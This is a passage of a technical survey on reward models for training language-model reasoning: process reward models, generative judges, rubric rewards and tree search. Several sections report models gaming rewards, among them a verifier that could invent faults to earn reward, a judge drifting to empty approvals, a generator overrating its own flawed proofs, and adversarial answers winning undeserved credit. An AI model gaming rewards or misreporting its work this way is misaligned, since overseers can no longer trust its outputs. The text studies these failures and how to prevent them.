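Zhang and colleagues followed this recipe with more data but were disappointed with the results. To find out why, they trained PRMs from the same starting model on four sets of labels and gave them two tests. In the first, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and its score is the average accuracy of its choices on seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, the PRM had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves every solution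 gets 0.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of eight (%) | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels worked by far the best for finding errors and used the least data. The differences were small for choosing answers, and no PRM in the table matched a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%.

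Rollout labels did worst on olympiad problems. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 54.4% of fully correct solutions and found the error in 12.1% of faulty ones. The labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that the policy finishes correctly only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%, so the valid step usually gets a 0. If a step is wrong but the policy still reaches the right answer 20% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%, so the wrong step usually gets a 1. Because the labels measure what the policy can do from that point, a PRM that learns them as judgements of correctness learns a lot of noise.

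Soft labels don't solve this, because they train the PRM to give a correct step on a hard problem a score of, say, 0.4. Requiring more than one successful rollout for a positive label made both test scores worse, so Zhang and colleagues advise developers who must rely on rollouts to count a step as wrong only if every rollout fails.

Their remedy was to keep a solution only if two imperfect labellers, the rollouts and a language-model judge, agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions survived, and a PRM trained on these matched one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter on more data to train the PRMs they released. The one with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the one with 72 billion scored 78.3, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The smaller one narrowly beat majority voting at choosing among eight solutions, by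 67.6% to 66.2%.

### Progress under a separate prover

A search program may want the value of a position, but training needs to know what a particular step contributed. If a solution is already nearly finished, almost any sensible next line will have a high value. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed to score a step by the change in value that it causes, which is its advantage. They also proposed to measure the change under a different policy from the one in training, which they call the prover. If V^μ is the expected final reward when the prover μ finishes the solution, the score of a step is

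V^μ(after the step) − V^μ(before the step)

A prover can be too weak or too strong to distinguish good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover fails both before and after the good step 7−5=2, so the step scores 0. A very strong prover solves the puzzle from anywhere. Even after the bad step 6×7=42, it writes that this is a dead end, goes back and finds the answer, so that step also scores 0. A useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones. Setlur and colleagues showed that a prover weaker than the policy being trained can still improve it. In practice, they used the policy itself as the prover, giving it several attempts at each problem and keeping the best.

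They trained networks to predict this progress and added the prediction to the policy's own value estimate during search. This search was more than 8% more accurate than search with an outcome reward model and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient in computation. The labels still come from rollouts, so they contain sampling noise, and subtracting one estimate from another increases it. With eight rollouts on each side and values near 0.5, the typical error of the difference is about 0.25, which is as large as the true effect of many individual steps.

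### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

A reward model can also score steps without step labels or extra rollouts. Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked out the method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, using the same relation between rewards and probabilities as DPO. Cui and colleagues (2025) built it into a training procedure called PRIME.

Take a language model π_φ, which will serve as the reward model, and a frozen reference model π_ref. Define the reward of a complete answer y to question x as

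r(y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and train π_φ so that σ(r(y)) predicts whether y is correct. This needs only outcome labels. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β log [π_φ(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t is everything before token t. Each term is a reward for one token, and adding the terms for all the tokens in a step gives a reward for the step. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of 7−5=2 from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered that of 6×7=42 from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards are 0.1 × log 2.5 ≈ +0.09 and 0.1 × log ⅓ ≈ −0.11.

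One can split a total into parts in many ways, so it takes a further argument to show that these parts mean something. Let qₜ be the sum of the first t terms, and let y_≤t be the text so far. Then exp(qₜ/β) = π_φ(y_≤t | x) / π_ref(y_≤t | x). Now let the reference model finish the answer, and average exp(r(y)/β) over the possible endings z:

Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y_≤t) × [π_φ(y_≤t | x) π_φ(z | x, y_≤t)] / [π_ref(y_≤t | x) π_ref(z | x, y_≤t)]

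The reference model's probability of z cancels, and the probabilities π_φ(z | x, y_≤t) add up to 1. What remains is exp(qₜ/β), and therefore

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average E is over the reference model's endings. The running total is thus a kind of value, and the reward for a step is the change in that value.

This value is unusually optimistic because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best endings. If half the endings have a reward of 1 and half have −1, the ordinary average is 0, but with β at 0.1 the formula gives 0.93. The derivation guarantees only that the step rewards are consistent with r. If π_φ scores whole answers inaccurately, its step rewards will be inaccurate too.

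PRIME's main advantage is that the reward model π_φ can keep learning during reinforcement learning. The answer check already gives the policy's new answers outcome labels, and these are enough to update π_φ.

The method has so far been weak at detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models, the EurusPRMs, and measured 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. The models scored 61.6% and 62.0% when choosing among eight solutions, below the majority vote. Another version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 43.2 on ProcessBench in later tests at Meta. These scores are evidence against using implicit rewards to check proofs. They are less informative about PRIME, which needs rewards that point in the right direction on average over many samples.

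### Why DeepSeek abandoned step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts, citing the risk of reward hacking and two problems with labeling steps. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A long chain of thought full of half-finished ideas doesn't divide into obvious steps the way a Game of 24 solution does. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek still found PRMs good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the added computation.

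DeepSeek gives no numbers for this attempt and stresses that its failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable. The Qwen experiments support the complaint about automatic labels, and they also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how developers make those labels.

### Newer designs

Most PRMs judge each step separately, and PRM800K's labels stop at the first error. This suits textbook solutions but not search traces, in which a model makes a mistake, notices it and goes back. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, link the scores of successive steps. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: the break probability bₜ, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability ρₜ, that it fixes an earlier error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step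 t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ρₜ

starting from p₀ = 1. Suppose a model writes 6×7=48, and the break probability is 0.9. The score drops to 0.1. In the next line the model corrects 48 to 42, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05. The score goes back up to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82. A PRM that treats everything after the first error as wrong would have left it near 0.1.

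The last score depends on all the earlier ones, so a label for the whole solution also trains the step scores. Gan and colleagues trained their PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. They tested it in a beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the four best partial solutions in several ways and keeps the best four results. Removing repair lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points, and stopping the outcome labels from influencing earlier steps lowered it by 6.7. The PRM scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, higher than an ordinary PRM trained on human labels but lower than Qwen's filtered PRM, which scored 73.5.

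The preference reward models ordinarily used in RLHF are trained only on their score at the last token, so their scores partway through an answer are close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties to the training loss, the squared difference between each partial score and the final score, and the squared difference between neighbouring scores. The mean is the prediction that minimises average squared error, so the partial scores move towards the expected final score given the text so far, which is what a value function estimates.

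Given the first half of two answers, a standard reward model based on Qwen3 32B correctly predicted which would win 60.1% of the time. The new version did so 88.9% of the time and was no less accurate on finished answers. On ProcessBench, a version trained on mathematics using only outcome labels scored 44.9, slightly above the implicit PRM's 43.2 and far below the 78.3 of the best step-labelled model. ProcessBench tests how well a model judges whether steps are valid, but this model estimates the expected outcome, which Nikulkov points out is not a measure of the quality of the text so far.

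A reward model can also use evidence from the policy's internal activations. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network of 46 million parameters on these activations to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The activations include attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Adding the network to several reinforcement learning methods raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct by 2.88 points on average. Although it is called the Attention Process Reward Model, it gives one score to a whole answer, so it can't locate an error.

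Han and colleagues justify it by proving that different attention patterns can produce the same output, so a text-based reward cannot tell them apart. The argument is weak because patterns with the same output also have the same effect on everything the model computes next. Their measurements are better evidence. Among correct solutions, the scores correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with another model's ratings of the reasoning. After controlling for the question, correctness and length, however, the scores explained only about 2% more of the variation in those ratings.

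Rollouts of proofs in ordinary English have no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses those labels to train a verifier that reads the English text. Lean checks validity, so its results do not depend on how well any policy can finish the proof. The method still requires translating the English into Lean, and a mistranslated step can get the wrong label.

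### Checking a PRM before using it

The most direct way to test a PRM is to give it solutions with known errors. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes several benchmarks that do this. In MR-GSM8K and similar sets, the model must find the first error in solutions to existing problems, and ProcessBench extends this task to olympiad-level problems. PRMBench labels each step with a specific type of error. A language model inserted these errors, and people verified them. Big-Bench Mistake covers logical puzzles, and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine, biology and code.

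PRMs should be tested separately on solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step, because checking the answer cannot catch them. Zhang and colleagues extracted these cases from ProcessBench. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM found the error in 13.9% of them, a model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Qwen's two released PRMs in 53.9% and 58.1%. Another warning sign is when a PRM often gives its lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer. Four openly available PRMs did this in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly judging the answer.

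If a reward model will be used to pick answers, the developer can measure how often it picks the right one and compare that with majority voting. Skill at finding errors is a poor guide to skill at picking answers. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench, which tests error-finding, but it chose the right answer from eight candidates 68.9% of the time, almost as often as the PRM of the same size (69.3%).

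Guiding a search is a harder test for a PRM because it has to compare unfinished solutions. Gan and colleagues ran beam search on 500 MATH problems, with twelve extensions per partial solution. Accuracy was 61.4% with an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels, 75.8% with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 79.8% with their own. A network the same size as theirs, trained only to predict the final outcome from each step, reached 74.9%. So predicting success can be more useful in a search than judging whether each step is correct.

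Good results on these tests don't guarantee that a PRM will be useful as a training reward. Gan and colleagues also trained policies with step scores, using them only on problems where every sampled answer had failed. Training with the answer check alone raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. Adding the ordinary PRM's step scores erased that gain, leaving accuracy at 59.0%. Accuracy reached 63.3% with Qwen's PRM and 65.4% with the PRM from Gan and colleagues.

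## Training a reward model that reasons before it judges

The reward models covered so far read a solution once and output numbers. Their computation grows with the length of the solution, but not with how hard a mistake is to find. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it judges whether the solution is right, so it can redo a calculation or try to justify a step.

### Writing before scoring

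*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a school math problem in which someone buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off for the pair. The solution being scored ignored the word "each" and priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. An ordinary outcome reward model gave this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The generative model calculated the price, found the mismatch and gave the solution a 0.15% chance.

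To turn a written verdict into a number, the researchers ended each assessment by asking whether the answer was correct, and read off the probability that the model gave to the token "Yes". An assessment can contain mistakes of its own, so they sampled 32 and averaged. For question x, solution y and assessments v₁ to v_K, the reward is

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ)

The reward model learned to write assessments by imitating examples written by another language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini was given a correct solution to refer to, and the researchers kept the assessments whose verdict matched the known label. Providing the solution mattered because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so filtering on the verdict alone left many poor assessments in the data.

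Using the trained model to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, a model trained only on GSM8K raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. Most of the model's advantage over an ordinary outcome reward model came from writing out its reasoning before judging, since a version that answered "Yes" or "No" straight away did about as well as the ordinary model, or slightly better.

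### What a judgement costs

An ordinary reward model produces one output token per judgement. RM-R1, a generative reward model, produces roughly 900 to 1,100 tokens, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) measured the computation needed to check 32 solutions to a competition problem once each. Heimdall, a generative verifier, used nearly 76 times as much computation as an ordinary verifier, and over 50% more than writing the solutions took.

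Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put this cost into a formula. If writing a solution takes one unit of computation, an assessment takes λ units, and each of S solutions gets V assessments, the total is

C = S(1 + λV)

They let their fine-tuned judge write assessments up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 assessments, writing and judging a solution took 65 times as much computation as writing it alone. When computation was limited, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better. The judge needed 8 times the computation to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It helped most on hard problems. Voting needs final answers that can match, so it can't replace a judge when the task is to write a proof.

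In reinforcement learning the judge assesses every sampled answer, so it is valuable to make each judgment less expensive. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared judges on HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded on about a dozen criteria each. Cheap judges cut the cost of grading by around 99%, mainly because their tokens cost less rather than because they used fewer. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reduces the number of tokens by having the judge write out its reasoning only when its internal uncertainty is high.

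### Rewarding correct verdicts

A developer can train the judge by reinforcement learning, either after imitation or instead of it. The judge reads a solution already labeled correct or incorrect, writes its own assessment, and receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. The verdict can be checked this way even when the solutions have no final answer to compare.

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge much more than imitation does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two stories a larger reference model would prefer. The judge agreed with the reference model 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

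A yes-or-no reward is also easy to earn for bad reasons. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges of mathematical proofs on about 20,000 labelled examples. Early in training, the judge tended to accept proofs in a few words, whereas a rejection needed a long explanation of the flaw. When every assessment had the same total weight in training, each token in a short approval carried more weight, and the judge drifted towards nearly empty assessments. Weighting every token equally instead made the judge long-winded and repetitive. A mixture of the two weightings kept the length stable.

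They also used another model to screen out assessments with loops, garbled remarks or abrupt conclusions, regardless of the verdict. The filter flagged at most 2% of assessments, but without it such text could earn a reward by luck and become more common, sometimes ruining the judge within ten training steps. The finished 32-billion-parameter judge correctly judged 82.4% of the proofs in a human-labelled test set, up from 72.5%.

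A judge's reasoning can be fluent but wrong. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's stated reasons match the reasons people gave, so a correct verdict with bad reasons receives little reward.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge for proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a generative reward model to train a language model to write proofs in ordinary English. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

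The verifier, as they call the judge, lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score is s, its reward is

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore gets half the reward.

This reward has a loophole. When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To close it, mathematicians rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor:

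R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the reward, so the ratings are weaker evidence than new human ratings would have been.

### Training the prover to grade itself

The proof writer, or generator, could now learn from the verifier's score. But Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof Y and an analysis Z of that proof, ending with its own score s′. With s now standing for the verifier's score, the reward is

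R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z)

Suppose the layout is right and the meta-verifier gives full marks to every honest analysis. A correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. A proof with minor gaps, honestly described, earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and nothing if it rates it as perfect. Honest self-assessment always increases the reward, but a correct proof with a bad self-assessment still earns 0.76, more than any flawed proof can. The generator therefore earns the most by looking for faults and repairing them before giving the final version.

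This brings part of the search procedure into the model, since the policy learns to score its own work.

Each round of training began with the verifier. The generator then started from the verifier's weights, and the next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both. In the end, a single network wrote the proofs and judged them.

### Labelling new proofs without people

A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues used extra computation to label proofs that mathematicians would otherwise have labelled. For each new proof, the verifier writes n independent analyses. The meta-verifier then runs m checks on each analysis that reports a fault, and the analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.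 If the checks confirm none of the reported faults, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to a mathematician or are discarded.

The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and because repeated attempts find faults that a single attempt misses. If one analysis has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, and the attempts are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight analyses will spot it. The procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that in spot checks these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

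The finished model was tested on hard contest problems with a large search, which began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision. The model then revised the best proofs to address the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

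People marked the proofs, so these scores don't depend on the verifier's ratings of its own proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model had usually identified the real faults. Shao and colleagues don't compare this model with one trained against an ordinary reward model, so the results don't show how much the written judgements contributed.

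### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

Averaging several verdicts treats one objection among many approvals as probable noise. But in a difficult proof, the objection may come from the only check that found the error. Some developers therefore accept a proof only if every independent check accepts it.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier for undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs from a 35-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 94 held-out proofs labelled by experts. In the table below, F1 combines the two preceding columns, as on ProcessBench. Each row for their verifier adds to the previous row, except that the reward for sound reasons replaces the reward for verdicts alone.

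| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
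| Added valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding the verifier for sound reasons also made its verdicts more accurate. The largest gain came from balancing valid and invalid proofs in the training data, since a verifier trained mostly on invalid proofs rejected too many valid ones.

Requiring eight approvals raised F1 from 79.1 to 82.1 while rejecting few additional valid proofs, but it accepted far more invalid proofs than eight independent checks would. A single check wrongly accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If the errors were independent, all eight checks would accept an invalid proof less than once in 100,000 cases, but they accepted 15%. They would also have accepted only about 19% of valid proofs, instead of 79.4%. The checks evidently tend to make the same mistakes on the same proofs,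 so repeating them removes the verifier's occasional errors but not its consistent ones.

### Rubrics as rewards

Outside mathematics, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for one question) lets the judge assess several narrow points instead of overall quality.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time of day, the judge only copies out the answer given in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge is not given the correct answer, so it can't copy that by mistake. It is also not given the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. For criteria that need interpretation, the judge compares the response with a written reference and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

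The rubric marks some criteria as essential. If the response fails any of these, or only partly meets two or more, the reward is zero, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer. The judge was trained with reinforcement learning on the median scores of several frontier models, and its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%.

The researchers then built 1,000 abnormal responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the judge wrongly gave them credit. They repeated the test with each safeguard removed.

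| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | Wrong credit: no final answer (%) | Wrong credit: irrelevant (%) | Wrong credit: wrong but plausible (%) | Wrong credit: adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Judge can see the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
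| No comparison by a program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four versions look about equally good on ordinary responses, and the one without a program check is marginally the best. Clear differences appear only on abnormal responses, which a policy may well learn to write if they earn a reward. Even with every safeguard, 18% of the adversarial responses got undeserved credit.

Policies trained on the rubric rewards averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies trained with answer checks alone. The improvement was modest but appeared with all three training sets.

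Other designs change how the judge's assessment becomes a number. *RRC* (2026) has the judge rank several responses and builds the reward from the ranking, because judge models are better at comparing responses than at scoring them consistently. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) has a model write a rubric and an assessment, then feeds both to an ordinary scalar reward model, which produces the score.

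### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

DeepSeek-R1 used separately trained scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek's report on a later generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes dropping scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, developers wrote or collected rubrics for these tasks, and a generative reward model scores the policy's answers against them. Rule-based checks and test cases still handle tasks that are easy to verify.

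The policy and the judge are the same network. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer and also to judge, so an improvement in its reasoning can benefit both. DeepSeek reports that this made scoring robust and required only a small, varied set of human annotations, since the model applies its own reasoning to new cases. The report gives no figures for the effect of this change alone. (The models trained this way were specialists in particular fields, which DeepSeek later distilled into one.)

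Earlier evidence makes it plausible that sharing helps. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that a judge improved when its training data also included correct solutions to imitate, and that learning to write assessments made the model better at solving problems. However, too many solutions in the mixture made the judge worse.

### Judging what a model cannot yet produce

A judge can train a policy beyond the policy's current ability only if the judge can recognise good answers that the policy rarely produces. Researchers call the difference between producing and recognising such answers the generation–verification gap. The gap is wide in the Game of 24, because anyone can check that 6×(2+2) makes 24, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. It is much less dependable for proofs. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious logical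 flaws.

Having a reliable reference makes judging much easier. Kong and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade other models' assessments of proofs. The model could prove only 20.5% of the undergraduate problems and 2.2% of the doctoral-level ones, but when it was given an expert's analysis, its grades agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

Without that help, a model's skill at proving only partly predicts its skill at judging. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models and settings on 31 doctoral-level problems. Proving ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the rate of correctly rejecting invalid proofs, but only 0.21 with overall F1. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort was the best prover, at 62.1%, but it rejected so many valid proofs over trivial omissions that its F1 was 58.0. GLM-5.2 proved only 36.0% but had the best F1, 68.1. Training can widen the gap between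 the two skills. The 35-billion-parameter verifier began as a much weaker prover than GPT-5.5 and ended as a better judge on the held-out proofs, although its training data included other proofs from the same benchmark, which probably gave it some advantage.

A model that can avoid an error when writing a proof may still miss it when checking one. Proofs with reasoning mistakes or incomplete arguments made up 30% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted.

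### Do a shared judge and policy share blind spots?

If one network writes and judges, a false belief that leads it to write a bad step may also lead it to approve that step. Reinforcement learning would then reward the error. The correlated failures of the eight checks show this danger in repeated runs of one model, and using different models does not remove it. Yang and colleagues kept a label only when five judgements by three models from different companies all agreed. They then had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs, defined by the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs and how it was prompted. They discarded 12 groups because people disagreed with the unanimous labels too often. In the remaining 18, agreement averaged 94.3%.

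DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that shared blind spots need not stop progress. Its training used one family of models throughout and no human labels towards the end, yet mathematicians gave its proofs very high marks. But mathematicians had supplied the first scores and the first ratings of the analyses, and the meta-verifier was trained to catch one kind of dishonesty. The result supports using a shared judge that starts from good human labels, but it is weaker evidence for using one that has only a rubric in a field where nobody marks the final work.

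As Lee and colleagues found with summaries, a more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories using two kinds of judge, one that reasoned before choosing between two stories and one that answered at once. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed test. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the reference model. Judges larger than the policy continued to help, especially those that answered at once. Among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

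This is only weak evidence against reasoning itself. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and story writing has no correct answers. The reference model also answered at once and belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges it favoured. In one pair of runs, the policy trained by the judge that answered at once began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it preferred the story from the policy trained by the judge that answered at once in only 42.

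## Running a search to produce better reasoning than the model's own

A language model can learn from a search only if the search finds better solutions than the model writes on its own, and uses little enough compute to run on thousands of problems. The search procedure selects which partial solution to extend next.

### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest procedure is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure the most it could gain, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on worked mathematics solutions and tested it on 500 MATH problems. With one answer per problem, it solved about 40%. With 64 answers per problem, at least one was correct for nearly 85%. Best-of-N would reach that second figure only if the scorer picked a correct answer whenever there was one, so real scorers achieve only part of the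 gain.

Beam search extends only the few highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, which saves the computation needed to finish bad attempts. But it never returns to a step it has dropped. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 7, if the scorer overrates 6×7=42 and the search drops 7−5=2, it can no longer reach the answer through that step.

A best-first search avoids this by keeping every partial solution in a queue and always extending the one with the highest score, so it can return to 7−5=2 later. But it still never revises a score.

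### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method inside AlphaZero, revises its scores as it goes. It stores the partial solutions as a tree with the question at the root, and for each step it records how often the search has passed through it and the average value found beyond it. One pass, called a simulation, has four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising step at each point until it reaches a partial solution that it has not yet extended.
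2. Expansion: the policy writes several possible next steps from there, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. Evaluation: a value network scores the new position, or the policy finishes the solution and a program checks the answer.
4. Back-up: the program adds that result to the average of every step on the path back to the root, and adds one to each step's visit count.

What counts as most promising in the selection stage depends on a formula. AlphaZero uses a rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees), which picks the step a with the highest

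Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after taking step a in state s, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that step (its prior), N(s, a) is the number of visits to the step, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all the steps available in s. The first term favours steps with a high average value. The second is a bonus for steps with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search visits the step. The constant c sets the balance between the two.

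The following numbers are invented. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made nine visits in total to three possible first steps of the puzzle, so √N(s) is 3.

| First step | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×7=42 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 × 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 7−5=2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A third start | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

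The policy gave 6×7 three times the probability of 7−5, and the search made most of its early visits there. Those visits found nothing, so the tenth visit goes to 7−5. If it also finds nothing, the average for 7−5 drops from 0.5 to 0.33 and its score drops to 0.49, which is still the highest. The search would move to the third start only after three failures in a row.

When the budget runs out, the program turns the visit counts into a new policy:

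π*(a | s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the new policy favours the most visited step. When τ = 1, each step's probability is its share of the visits. If the three average values in the example stay the same, the counts after 49 visits are 7, 40 and 2, so the search changes the policy's probabilities from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.14, 0.82 and 0.04. In expert iteration, the network learns to predict these new probabilities. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a step visited once may have a high average by luck, but a step gets many visits only if it keeps leading to good results.

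### What counts as one step

The rules of chess define what a move is, but in a search over text the designer has to choose. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares two options. If each move is a token, the program can list every possible move, but the tree becomes very deep. Making each move a sentence keeps the tree shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the program samples a few and never considers the rest.

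Raising that limit let their search solve many more Game of 24 puzzles. It solved 41.6% when it sampled at most 6 continuations at each point, 63.3% with at most 20, and 74.5% with at most 50.

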